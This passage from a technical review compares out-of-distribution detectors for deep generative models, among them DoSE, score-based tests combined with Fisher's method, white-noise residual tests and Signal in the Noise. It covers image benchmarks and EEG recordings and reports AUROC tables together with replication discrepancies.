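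PixelCNN++ instead provides a separate probability and a separate prediction for every pixel. The likelihood ratio of Ren and colleagues relies on the probabilities. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) reran it with a small PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.79 on SVHN but only 0.04 on synthetic constant images.

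Their own test calculates a residual for each pixel by subtracting the value the model expects given the earlier pixels, then dividing the difference by its usual size. If the model's forecasts are right, the residuals of familiar images are white noise, so they are uncorrelated and have equal variances. The residuals of unfamiliar images have more structure. For instance, facial features in CelebA photographs were more evident in the residuals from a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 than in those from one trained on faces.

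To measure this structure, Wang and colleagues treat the d residuals as a sequence and compute the Box–Pierce statistic, a standard tool for time series:

$$Q=d\sum_{l}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

Here ρ̂_l is the average product of two residuals l places apart, which estimates their correlation. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the test uses only distances that are multiples of 96, which pair each value with the same colour channel in a lower row. Other distances mostly add noise. With 3,072 residuals, each distance contributes about 1 to Q if the residuals are white noise, while a correlation of 0.1 adds about 31.

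The test requires good forecasts but not an accurate density. It also catches inputs that checking the length of the latent code would miss. In a Gaussian autoregressive model, the residuals are the latent code. A code that alternates between two values can have exactly the expected length, but its correlation at every even distance is 1. Papamakarios and colleagues recommend a related check on the model itself, by testing whether the codes of the training data look like independent normal draws.

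The table gives AUROCs for neural networks (PixelCNN++, or the similar PixelSNAIL for TinyImageNet) and for a linear model that predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier values. The two-sided test is the typicality test with the median instead of the average.

| Pair | Likelihood (network) | Two-sided likelihood (network) | White noise (network) | White noise (linear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
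| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet → CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| TinyImageNet → SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 → part of CIFAR-100 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

With a network, the white-noise test beats the two-sided test on every pair except TinyImageNet → SVHN. With a linear model, it does better still on six of the seven pairs, although that model cannot recognise objects. Most of these datasets evidently differ in how neighbouring pixels correlate, which can be detected without a deep network. The two datasets in the last row differ much less in this way because they come from the same collection of photographs. Wang and colleagues also left out the CIFAR-100 classes that overlap with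 CIFAR-10, namely vehicles and animals other than insects. On this pair, neither the network nor the linear model does much better than chance.

The best result on that pair came from a VAE. Wang and colleagues fitted the linear model to the VAE's reconstruction errors and tested the residuals for white noise, which gave an AUROC of 0.84 with 64 latent dimensions and 0.80 with 512. DoSE's reconstruction term cannot detect this signal because it sums the errors regardless of their arrangement. The signal is not reliable everywhere, since the 64-dimensional version scored only 0.64 on CIFAR-10 → CelebA. No test they tried was best on every pair, and they suggest designing unsupervised detectors for particular problems, using what is known about the likely outliers.

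## How do they compare with tests that work on any generative model?

A test can work on any differentiable generative model if it uses only an input's log-likelihood, or a bound on it, and its gradient with respect to the model's parameters. Bergamin and colleagues built such a test in 2022 by combining the typicality test, which uses the log-likelihood, with Rao's score test from 1948, which uses the gradient. It runs on Glow and VAEs, and also on PixelCNN++, which does not provide the statistics DoSE originally used.

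### The score statistic

The group treats OOD detection as a hypothesis test. Under the null hypothesis, the input comes from the model with its trained parameters θ₀. Under the alternative, it comes from the same kind of model with other parameters. Most classical tests of this sort require the parameters that fit the new input best, so a user would have to refit the network to every input. The group tried to approximate two of these tests with a few optimisation steps, but the calculations were unstable. The score test needs only the gradient at θ₀:

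$$S(x)=\nabla\ell(\theta_0)^{\top}I(\theta_0)^{-1}\nabla\ell(\theta_0),\qquad \ell(\theta)=\log p_\theta(x)$$

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how fast the input's log-likelihood changes as the parameters move away from their trained values. The Fisher information matrix I(θ₀) is the average of ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ over inputs drawn from the model, and its inverse corrects for parameters whose gradients are always large. S is roughly twice the log-likelihood that the input would gain from refitting the model to it. S is therefore similar to likelihood regret but takes less computation, because likelihood regret actually refits a VAE's encoder.

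The full matrix has a row and a column for every parameter. Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*, calculate that it would take about 7,700 terabytes to store for their Glow, which has 44 million parameters. Bergamin's group keeps only the diagonal and estimates it from the T training inputs:

$$S(x)\approx\sum_j\frac{g_j(x)^2}{F_j+\epsilon},\qquad F_j=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_j(x_t)^2$$

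Here g_j is the derivative with respect to parameter j, and ε = 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero. A parameter with a gradient of its usual size adds about 1 to the sum.

Omitting the scaling gives the plain gradient norm, which is less reliable. On CIFAR-10 → SVHN, the gradient norm did better than the score statistic with all five models the group trained (AUROCs of 0.784 to 0.859, against 0.641 to 0.794). But on SVHN → CIFAR-10 with a hierarchical VAE, its AUROC was 0.101, while the score statistic's was 0.986.

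The method requires a backward pass through the network for each training image, to estimate the F's, and then for each image under test. The group computed these gradients one image at a time because the faster methods it knew of work only for simple kinds of layer, but it recommends a software library that handles whole batches. DoSE's statistics for Glow require only a forward pass.

### Fisher's method

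The two statistics have different scales, so the group converts each to a p-value, the share of held-out familiar inputs with a higher value. For CIFAR-10, MNIST and FashionMNIST it set aside 3,000 test images for this purpose. Fisher's method then combines k p-values into

$$X^2=-2\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln p_j.$$

If the k tests are independent and the input is familiar, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. For two tests, the combined p-value is p₁p₂(1 − ln p₁p₂). Two p-values of 0.03 combine to 0.007, so a 1% threshold flags the input, although neither test would have flagged it alone. P-values of 0.001 and 0.5 combine to 0.004.

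Unlike DoSE-KDE, this procedure is one-sided. It treats only high values as suspicious, which can be wrong. The AUROC of 0.101 above means that unfamiliar images had smaller gradients than familiar ones, which a two-sided density could have picked up. The same thing happened when the group fitted a mixture of 50 Gaussians to CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN. The score statistic had an AUROC of 0.351, and DoSE-KDE scored higher than Fisher's method (0.657 against 0.610).

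### When one test fails and the other succeeds

Bergamin and colleagues justify the pairing with two Gaussian examples. The data follow a standard Gaussian in D dimensions, and the model is a Gaussian with unit variance whose mean, the only parameter, is correctly fitted at zero. The gradient for an input x is then x itself. For a batch of n inputs, the two statistics are

$$T_{\text{score}}=\Bigl\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i\Bigr\rVert^2,\qquad T_{\text{typ}}=\left|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert x_i\rVert^2-\frac D2\right|.$$

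In the first example, two OOD inputs come from the same Gaussian restricted to positive coordinates. Their lengths have the usual distribution, so the typicality test cannot detect them. But they point in similar directions, which makes their sum longer. In 100 dimensions, the score statistic averages 327 for these pairs, compared with 200 for familiar pairs, which have a standard deviation of 28.

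In the second example, a single OOD input lies at the origin. Its score statistic is zero, the least suspicious possible value, but the typicality test detects it easily.

The first example depends on having two inputs. With a single input, both statistics depend only on the length of x, and T_typ is half the distance between T_score and D. The positive-coordinate inputs then pass both tests. The examples are therefore weaker evidence for combining the statistics on single images, the setting that matters most.

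Fisher's method also assumes that the two statistics are independent. For a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, their correlation on held-out images was −0.014, but a correlation near zero doesn't establish independence. In the Gaussian example with 3,072 dimensions, one statistic determines the other, yet their correlation is only about 0.02, and a threshold meant to allow 1% false alarms would allow about 2.6%. Better evidence for the PixelCNN++ is that the combined values of in-distribution images followed the predicted chi-squared curve. A user could avoid the assumption by setting the threshold from combined scores on held-out data, as DoSE does.

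### Limiting false discoveries

A fixed false-alarm rate can be unhelpful when OOD inputs are rare. If 10 inputs in 10,000 are OOD, a rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged inputs, and p-values make it possible to limit that instead. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the n p-values and flags the k smallest, where k is the largest number for which

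$$p_{(k)}\le\frac{\alpha k}{n}.$$

With independent p-values, the false discovery rate is then at most α.

With a model trained on FashionMNIST, the procedure caught most digits at low values of α and flagged few clothes. With one trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only five images at any α below 0.2, and all five were from CIFAR-10. Each probably had a statistic above all 3,000 validation values, which gives a p-value of zero and so flags the image at any threshold. Apparently no house-number image had a statistic that high. Among the other 7,000 CIFAR-10 test images, about 2.3 should exceed the validation maximum of each statistic by chance, or nearly five in all.

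The group's plots show the share of familiar images that the procedure flags, which stays below α. This differs from the false discovery rate, the share of flagged images that are familiar, which was 100% for those five images.

### The same statistics, combined in two ways

Bergamin and colleagues compared their method with DoSE twice. In the first comparison, both methods use the typicality and score statistics and differ only in how they combine them. The table gives AUROCs for single images.

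| Pair and model | Typicality | Score | Fisher's method | DoSE-KDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FashionMNIST → MNIST** | | | | |
| PixelCNN++ with dropout | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.882 |
| PixelCNN++ without dropout | 0.758 | 0.938 | 0.954 | 0.938 |
| Glow, RMSProp optimiser | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| Glow, Adam optimiser | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.875 |
| Three-layer VAE | 0.488 | 0.958 | 0.938 | 0.950 |
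| **CIFAR-10 → SVHN** | | | | |
| PixelCNN++, first model | 0.646 | 0.641 | 0.683 | 0.657 |
| PixelCNN++, second model | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.724 |
| Glow, RMSProp optimiser | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| Glow, Adam optimiser | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| Three-layer VAE | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 | 0.818 |

Fisher's method does better in eight of the ten rows. It does worse in the other two, where the typicality test is at or below chance, because it weights both tests equally. On CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, the two methods differ by less than 0.01 and no AUROC reaches 0.6.

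In three of the FashionMNIST rows, DoSE-KDE's AUROC is within 0.001 of that of the score statistic alone, so the typicality statistic seems to have little effect. This is probably because a KDE's penalties are unbounded, so one statistic with a long tail can dominate the sum of log-densities, whereas p-values put both statistics on the same scale.

PixelCNN++ has the most to gain from a model-agnostic test, but it gets the worst results on CIFAR-10 → SVHN. The likelihood ratio and the white-noise test, which suit autoregressive models, did better on that pair, although the networks were trained differently. Detection doesn't always require a deep model. On FashionMNIST → MNIST, the plain likelihood of a probabilistic principal component analysis, a linear model with 50 components, had an AUROC of 0.973, higher than any result in the table.

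### Model-specific against model-agnostic statistics

The second comparison is more directly relevant to whether splitting the likelihood is worthwhile. It compares Fisher's method applied to the two model-agnostic statistics with DoSE using its original statistics, on the Glow trained with Adam and the three-layer VAE.

| Model and pair | Fisher's method, model-agnostic | DoSE, model-specific |
|---|---|---|
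| Glow, CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.861 | 0.782 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.578 | 0.570 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.902 | 0.966 |
| Glow, FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.884 | 0.957 |
| VAE, FashionMNIST → MNIST | 0.938 | 0.976 |
| VAE, CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.861 | 0.882 |
| VAE, CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100 | 0.589 | 0.561 |
| VAE, CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.862 | 0.820 |

Each side scores higher in four rows, and DoSE's average AUROC is only 0.005 higher. The model-specific statistics do best on FashionMNIST, where they score higher with both models.

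Some of these margins are too small to trust. When the group trained five copies of the VAE on CIFAR-10, Fisher's method averaged 0.884 on SVHN, with a standard deviation of 0.014. Its lead over DoSE's 0.882 is much smaller than that deviation, so it could be due to variation between training runs. DoSE's figures are given without standard deviations. The comparison also changes both the statistics and the rule for combining them, so their effects can't be separated, and the paper doesn't specify whether DoSE used a KDE or an SVM.

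### Why did DoSE fall from 0.973 to 0.782?

Morningstar and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.973 for DoSE-KDE and 0.955 for DoSE-SVM with Glow on CIFAR-10 → SVHN. Bergamin's rerun gave 0.782. The likelihood and the typicality test each scored almost the same in both studies, so the discrepancy comes from adding the latent density and the log-determinant. With them, the AUROC was about 0.10 above the typicality test's in the original experiments and 0.08 below it in the rerun.

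The two Glow models are about equally deep, but the groups trained them differently:

- **Optimisation.** Morningstar's group trained for 250 epochs with the Adamax optimiser and raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten. Bergamin's used Adam, batches of 32 images and another group's code.
- **Regularisation.** Morningstar's group added a penalty on the weights to limit memorisation. Bergamin and colleagues describe no such penalty.
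- **Coupling layers.** The small networks inside them were convolutional stacks in one study and "highway" networks, which have gated shortcuts, in the other.
- **Ensembling.** Morningstar's group trained five models per dataset and could pool them, whereas the rerun used one.

Ensembling is an unlikely explanation, since DoSE-KDE also beat its competitors with single models. Memorisation is more plausible, but severe memorisation should also have worsened the typicality test's results, which were about as good as before.

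The simplest explanation is that the two networks learned nearly the same ranking of images by likelihood but divided the likelihood differently. The training objective allows this, because a flow's density does not determine that division. This is still a hypothesis, because neither group varied the differences between the models one at a time. Bergamin and colleagues remark only that their models are somewhat different. The rerun of DoSE-KDE on a flow-matching model scored 0.802, which is also closer to the lower figure, but that model is another kind of flow.

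*Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) lists AUROCs for DoSE that match the original DoSE-KDE results to the last digit, so they are not an independent replication of the higher result.

### Resizing, reruns and conflicting figures

CelebA photographs measure 218 by 178 pixels, but a model trained on CIFAR-10 takes 32-by-32 images. Bergamin and colleagues shrank the photographs with three standard methods and ran the same detectors on each resulting set.

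| Model and score | Bilinear | Lanczos | Nearest pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, likelihood | 0.531 | 0.750 | 0.932 |
| Glow, Fisher's method | 0.482 | 0.646 | 0.902 |
| VAE, likelihood | 0.564 | 0.756 | 0.896 |
| VAE, Fisher's method | 0.548 | 0.678 | 0.862 |

Changing how the images are shrunk raises the same Glow's AUROC from chance to above 0.9. Bilinear shrinking produces smoother images, while the nearest-pixel method copies single pixels and leaves abrupt steps between neighbours. A flow that relies on predicting pixels from their neighbours should assign a much lower likelihood to the nearest-pixel images, whatever they show. The CelebA rows in the eight-row comparison use the nearest-pixel images. The likelihood's AUROC of 0.914 in the original DoSE experiments is also close to the nearest-pixel result, whereas other groups' lower figures match the bilinear one, so comparing CelebA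 results from different papers is risky.

Scores also vary between training checkpoints of the same model. Between two checkpoints of one Glow model with the same test likelihood, Fisher's method fell from 0.868 to 0.828 on CIFAR-10 → SVHN, and DoSE-KDE, using the same two statistics, fell from 0.851 to 0.782. Several of the differences between methods are smaller than these drops.

The paper gives conflicting AUROCs for the VAE trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST. Its main results list 0.938 for Fisher's method and 0.488 for the typicality test, but its appendix lists 0.971 and 0.834. The score statistic's AUROC is 0.958 in both places, so the likelihood estimate probably changed rather than the network. Averages over five training runs, 0.922 for Fisher's method and 0.506 for the typicality test, support the lower pair. If the appendix's 0.971 were right, DoSE's lead over Fisher's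 method would shrink from 0.038 to 0.005.

### Gradients layer by layer

Dauncey and colleagues give a theoretical reason to prefer gradients. Recoding the data multiplies the density by a factor that does not depend on the model's parameters, so the factor disappears from the gradient of the log-density with respect to those parameters. Le Lan and Dinh's objection to density-based detectors therefore does not apply to the gradient. For 20 CIFAR-10 images, switching from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and brightness changed the likelihood by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the image. By comparison, the average gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN that started the discussion was 1.07 bits per dimension.

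Despite this invariance, the gradient depends on the arrangement of the network's parameters as well as on the density. This may be why the score statistic varied so much between checkpoints with equal likelihoods.

Their method computes a separate squared gradient norm for each layer, which gives 1,353 norms in Glow. The layers differ in scale by orders of magnitude, so a few would dominate a single norm. They warn that in layers with very small gradients, the constant ε in Bergamin's formula would obscure the signal. The method fits a Gaussian to the logarithm of each norm on held-out data and adds up the log-densities. This is DoSE-KDE with Gaussians in place of KDEs and statistics that can be computed for any differentiable model.

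Over all 20 pairings of five image datasets, the new method's single-image AUROC with Glow averaged 0.852, compared with 0.726 for the typicality test. With diffusion models, the averages were closer, at 0.726 and 0.704. The new method did far worse than the typicality test at detecting SVHN images with a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 (0.557 against 0.901). With a VAE that generated poor images, both methods were close to chance.

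The group also tried Fisher's method on the same layer statistics, where its AUROC averaged 0.790, against 0.852 for the densities. Nearly half of that difference comes from one pair, ImageNet32 → traffic signs, where the densities scored 0.997 and Fisher's method 0.448. The p-values were two-sided this time, so Fisher's method had no information about which direction was suspicious, and neighbouring layers were strongly correlated. Bergamin's result in favour of Fisher's method therefore can't be assumed to hold for large sets of dependent statistics.

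### Likelihood and local dimension

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) start from the fact that models give some unfamiliar images high densities but never generate them. This can happen when the high-density region is so thin that it contains very little probability. Suppose a three-dimensional model has 99% of its probability in a flat sheet, with a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and 0.001 in the third. The other 1% is in a thread, with a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.001 in the other two. The density at the centre of the thread is about ten times that at the centre of the sheet, although only 1% of samples come from the thread.

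The local intrinsic dimension is 2 in the sheet and 1 in the thread. For a flow, the group estimates it by counting the singular values of the Jacobian from latent to input space that exceed a small threshold τ, calibrated on the training data. The log-determinant is the sum of the logarithms of the same singular values. With τ = 0.001, the singular values (1, 0.0001) give a dimension of 1 and (0.01, 0.01) give a dimension of 2, but both pairs have the same log-determinant. The dimension estimate therefore contains information that DoSE's three statistics for Glow lack. The detector flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high and its dimension is low.

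On FashionMNIST → MNIST, the method raised a flow's AUROC from 0.073 with the likelihood alone to 0.951. This figure is optimistic because the evaluation picks the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, which requires OOD examples. The evaluation also cannot give an AUROC below the likelihood's, because it can always set the second threshold to reject nothing. On SVHN → CIFAR-10, both methods score 0.987. The method so far works only on flows and diffusion models, so it is less general than the gradient tests.

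### Replacing the generative model

Ganguly and colleagues keep DoSE's second stage but drop the generative model. They argue that generative detectors focus on pixels instead of content, and they criticise DoSE for giving no way to identify informative statistics. Their method, Forte, encodes each image with three pretrained networks, CLIP, ViT-MSN and DINOv2, and computes four statistics from distances between the encodings. Precision measures whether the image falls within the neighbourhoods of familiar reference images, and density measures how often it does. Recall and coverage measure whether reference images fall within the image's neighbourhood. A KDE, a one-class SVM or a Gaussian mixture then learns which values are usual.

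The table collects the published AUROCs for models trained on CIFAR-10, or in Forte's case for CIFAR-10 reference images.

| Test | Model | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoSE-KDE, first report | Glow | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| DoSE, 2022 rerun | Glow | 0.782 | 0.966 |
| Typicality and score, Fisher's method | Glow | 0.861 | 0.902 |
| Layer-by-layer gradients | Glow | 0.875 | 0.516 |
| Likelihood and local dimension | Flow | 0.936 | 0.655 |
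| Forte with a Gaussian mixture | Pretrained encoders | 0.995 | 1.000 |

DoSE has two reported results on SVHN, and it beats the later tests of generative models in only one of them. Neither Dauncey's group nor Kamkari's ran DoSE on its own models, and the CelebA column combines results from images that were resized in different ways.

Forte's lead is much clearer, especially on CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-100, where it scored 0.976 and every likelihood-based test in these comparisons scored below 0.6. With thresholds set to detect 95% of the CIFAR-100 images, Forte wrongly flagged about 10% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with 92% for DoSE.

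The task is slightly different, however. The size of a test image's neighbourhood depends on the other images under test, so recall and coverage make Forte a two-sample test, as Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge. In a benchmark, thousands of unfamiliar images lie close to one another and far from the reference images, which makes them easier to detect. A single unfamiliar image among familiar ones has no similar images near it, so these two statistics should be less informative. Ganguly and colleagues argue that mixed batches are normal in practice.

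The encoders have also learned from very large outside collections of images, and that may matter more than the choice of test. Ding and colleagues compared three label-free scores on encodings of ImageNet photographs: a diffusion model's likelihood, the distance to the nearest neighbours and a measure based on principal components. For any one encoder, the average AUROCs of the three scores differed by no more than 0.03. Changing the encoder from MAE, which learns by filling in hidden parts of images, to DINOv2 raised the likelihood's average AUROC from 0.638 to 0.932. The nearest-neighbour distance, which requires no density model, reached 0.931 on DINOv2 encodings.

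## Do the statistics carry over to flow matching and diffusion models?

Glow maps an image to its latent code through a fixed chain of layers. Newer flows do this continuously. A point x_t starts as noise at time t = 0, moves with a velocity that a neural network computes, and arrives as data at t = 1:

$$\frac{dx_t}{dt}=v_t(x_t)$$

Solving this equation backwards from an image gives its latent code z = x₀. In flow matching, each training step draws an image and a noise sample, picks a random point on the straight line between them, and trains the network to predict the image minus the noise at that point.

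### From log-determinant to divergence

To find the log-determinant of such a flow, divide the path into many short steps of length h. Each step acts as a layer that maps x to x + h·v_t(x), with the Jacobian I + h·∂v_t/∂x. For small h, the log of its determinant is h times the trace of ∂v_t/∂x, the sum of the diagonal entries. This trace is the divergence ∇·v_t, the rate at which points around x spread apart. Adding up the steps gives the integral of the divergence, which is the log-determinant of the map from noise to data. DoSE uses the map from data to noise, so the sign changes:

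$$\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|=-\int_0^1\nabla\cdot v_t(x_t)\,dt,\qquad \log p(x)=\log p_Z(z)-\int_0^1\nabla\cdot v_t(x_t)\,dt$$

If points spread apart on their way from noise to data, the divergence is positive and lowers the likelihood. By contrast, the velocity v_t(x) = −x log 3 shrinks one-dimensional noise to a third of its width. Its divergence is always −1.10, so the log-determinant is 1.10 nats, the same as for the single layer f(x) = 3x. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) derives the formula from the continuity equation, which means that a flow moves probability without creating or destroying any. The integral has a plus sign in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026), where time runs from data to noise.

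Diffusion models learn to remove noise from images, and they usually generate images in random steps. But each also defines a deterministic equation, the probability-flow ODE, whose paths have the same distribution as the random process at every noise level. The divergence formula applies to this equation too, and *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space* (2025) points out that the formula requires no special network architecture. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) notes that the result for a diffusion model is usually only approximate, because the learned model and the numerical solution are both approximate. Flow matching and diffusion models therefore supply all three of DoSE's flow statistics: the latent log-density, the log-determinant and their sum.

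Two Glow models with the same density can divide it differently between the two terms. Flow matching reduces this problem because it has a single best velocity at each point, which is the average of image minus noise over all the lines that pass through that point. With unlimited data and a perfect network, every training run would give the same split, but real networks have to extrapolate to unfamiliar images, so the split may still vary there.

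### Numerical error and cost

The exact divergence takes one backward pass through the network per input dimension, or 3,072 passes for a small colour image at every step of the path. Hutchinson's estimator needs only one:

$$\nabla\cdot v_t\approx\varepsilon^{\top}\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial x}\,\varepsilon$$

Here ε is a random vector whose entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate averaged over ε equals the divergence, but the estimate from a single draw can be far off. If the velocity from the example above acts on each of 3,072 coordinates and ε is Gaussian, the true integral is about −3,375 nats and the single-draw estimate has a standard deviation of 86 nats, more than twice the latent log-density's standard deviation of 39 nats.

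Papers disagree on how much this noise matters. *Generative Models* (2026) calls it negligible in practice. With a single random vector, *Estimating Musical Surprisal from Audio in Autoregressive Diffusion Model Noise Spaces* (2025) found an average error of about 11% of the mean negative log-likelihood and considered this small. *Equivariant Flows* (2020) found that the error grew quickly with the number of particles in a physical system and ruined a calculation even for a very simple system. For DoSE, the error must be small compared with the differences between familiar inputs, a stricter requirement than being small compared with the total. The noise affects the log-determinant and the log-likelihood but not the latent log-density.

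The solver adds its own error. In the same example, 100 equal steps from data to noise stretch each coordinate by a factor of 2.98 instead of 3. The computed integral then differs from the log-determinant of the actual steps by about 18 nats over 3,072 coordinates. Because DoSE compares each value with those of familiar inputs, the solver's error makes the statistic less precise only if it varies between inputs.

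These calculations are also slow. Bomatter and colleagues needed about six minutes on their hardware to compute likelihoods for 1,000 images with their flow-matching models. They fitted DoSE's densities to 10,000 training images instead of all 45,000, which at that speed takes about one hour instead of four and a half.

### Testing whether the code looks like noise

Signal in the Noise, the detector that Bomatter and colleagues propose, does not use the divergence. The coordinates of a standard Gaussian are independent, so the 3,072 numbers in one image's code should look like separate draws from a standard normal distribution. The detector checks this with two statistics.

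The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the distribution of the D coordinates is from a normal one. At every value u, it compares F(u), the share of coordinates no greater than u, with the share Φ(u) that a standard normal distribution predicts:

$$A^2=D\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\frac{\bigl(F(u)-\Phi(u)\bigr)^2}{\Phi(u)\,\bigl(1-\Phi(u)\bigr)}\,\phi(u)\,du$$

Here φ is the standard normal density, and the denominator gives extra weight to differences in the tails.

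The other statistic is sensitive to patterns in how the coordinates are arranged. The code's power spectrum measures how much of the variation occurs at each frequency, and the statistic is the spectrum's standard deviation divided by its mean. This ratio is about 1 for independent normal draws. Regular patterns concentrate the power in a few frequencies, which raises the ratio.

DoSE's latent log-density depends only on a code's Euclidean length, and two invented codes show what the tests add. A code of randomly ordered 1s and −1s has exactly the expected length, but the Anderson–Darling statistic flags it because its values are not normally distributed. A Gaussian draw whose coordinates are sorted in ascending order still has normally distributed values, but the sorting shows up in its spectrum.

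The detector converts each statistic to its rank among held-out familiar inputs and uses the higher of the two ranks as the score. It sets the threshold using a second held-out set. The theorem behind this procedure gives only a loose bound on false alarms, although the paper describes the control as strict. With 5,000 calibration images and a 1% target, the theorem guarantees, with 95% confidence, only that the false-alarm rate is below about 16%. The measured rates were much closer to their targets.

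In *Making Generative Models Know What They Don’t Know via Hypothesis Testing*, Kurscheidt and Vergari also test a flow's latent codes to check whether the flow fits held-out data and to detect individual OOD inputs.

Bomatter and colleagues ran every method on the same flow-matching models, so the differences in AUROC come from the detectors.

| Pair | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE-KDE | Signal in the Noise |
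|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN → CelebA | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

DoSE gains 0.12 over the typicality test on CelebA → SVHN but at most 0.03 on the other pairs. On CelebA → CIFAR-10, the pair that best showed the benefit of splitting Glow's likelihood, DoSE scores slightly below the plain likelihood.

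DoSE did better on deliberately damaged CIFAR-10 images. Its AUROC averaged 0.78 over 19 kinds of damage, compared with 0.69 for the typicality test and 0.85 for Signal in the Noise. DoSE beat Signal in the Noise on seven of the 19, including contrast changes (0.70 against 0.60) and Gaussian blur (0.82 against 0.75), but scored much lower on JPEG compression (0.65 against 0.97) and pixelation (0.59 against 0.95).

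The Anderson–Darling statistic in Signal in the Noise wrongly flags some in-distribution photographs as out-of-distribution, because the flow fails to turn large areas of constant colour into Gaussian noise.

### A benchmark on brain recordings

Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested the same statistics on electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. They used two datasets. TUAB contains recordings from more than 2,300 people, and neurologists labelled the recordings normal or abnormal. CAUEEG covers 1,122 people diagnosed with normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. Each model input was a two-second segment from 19 channels, with 100 measurements per second per channel, or 3,800 numbers in total.

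The OOD inputs were altered copies of the test segments, which imitate faults that occur in practice:

- **Resampling** raises the sampling rate, so the signal looks smoother to a model that expects 100 Hz.
- **Channel shuffling** swaps electrodes, from two of the 19 up to all of them.
- **Re-referencing** measures the voltages against different electrodes.
- **Filtering** removes slow activity (a high-pass filter) or fast activity (a low-pass filter).

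For each dataset, the researchers trained a flow-matching model and solved its differential equation with Euler's method in 100 equal steps. They fitted DoSE's three densities to 10,000 validation segments. Each cell of the table gives the AUROC on TUAB, then on CAUEEG.

| Alteration | Likelihood | Typicality | DoSE-KDE | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled to 125 Hz | 0.369 / 0.286 | 0.559 / 0.587 | 0.556 / 0.760 | 0.947 / 0.956 |
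| Resampled to 150 Hz | 0.275 / 0.166 | 0.646 / 0.732 | 0.647 / 0.886 | 0.981 / 0.984 |
| Resampled to 200 Hz | 0.143 / 0.056 | 0.816 / 0.906 | 0.826 / 0.965 | 0.989 / 0.992 |
| 10% of channels shuffled | 0.607 / 0.622 | 0.521 / 0.552 | 0.543 / 0.711 | 0.754 / 0.759 |
| 50% of channels shuffled | 0.793 / 0.841 | 0.682 / 0.766 | 0.711 / 0.968 | 0.924 / 0.956 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.823 / 0.879 | 0.726 / 0.819 | 0.748 / 0.982 | 0.942 / 0.968 |
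| Reference: top of head | 0.950 / 0.992 | 0.937 / 0.991 | 0.987 / 1.000 | 0.998 / 0.997 |
| Reference: both temples | 0.927 / 0.982 | 0.896 / 0.976 | 0.973 / 1.000 | 0.997 / 0.997 |
| Reference: pairs of electrodes | 0.940 / 0.990 | 0.919 / 0.989 | 0.962 / 1.000 | 0.996 / 0.997 |
| High-pass filter, 2 Hz | 0.475 / 0.455 | 0.504 / 0.507 | 0.503 / 0.566 | 0.604 / 0.606 |
| High-pass filter, 4 Hz | 0.445 / 0.408 | 0.510 / 0.518 | 0.510 / 0.594 | 0.749 / 0.756 |
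| High-pass filter, 8 Hz | 0.367 / 0.291 | 0.546 / 0.589 | 0.544 / 0.626 | 0.872 / 0.899 |
| Low-pass filter, 45 Hz | 0.461 / 0.446 | 0.507 / 0.505 | 0.505 / 0.544 | 0.822 / 0.822 |
| Low-pass filter, 30 Hz | 0.246 / 0.186 | 0.649 / 0.700 | 0.644 / 0.943 | 0.986 / 0.987 |
| Low-pass filter, 15 Hz | 0.016 / 0.007 | 0.975 / 0.989 | 0.974 / 0.998 | 0.990 / 0.994 |
| Average | 0.522 / 0.507 | 0.693 / 0.742 | 0.709 / 0.836 | 0.903 / 0.911 |

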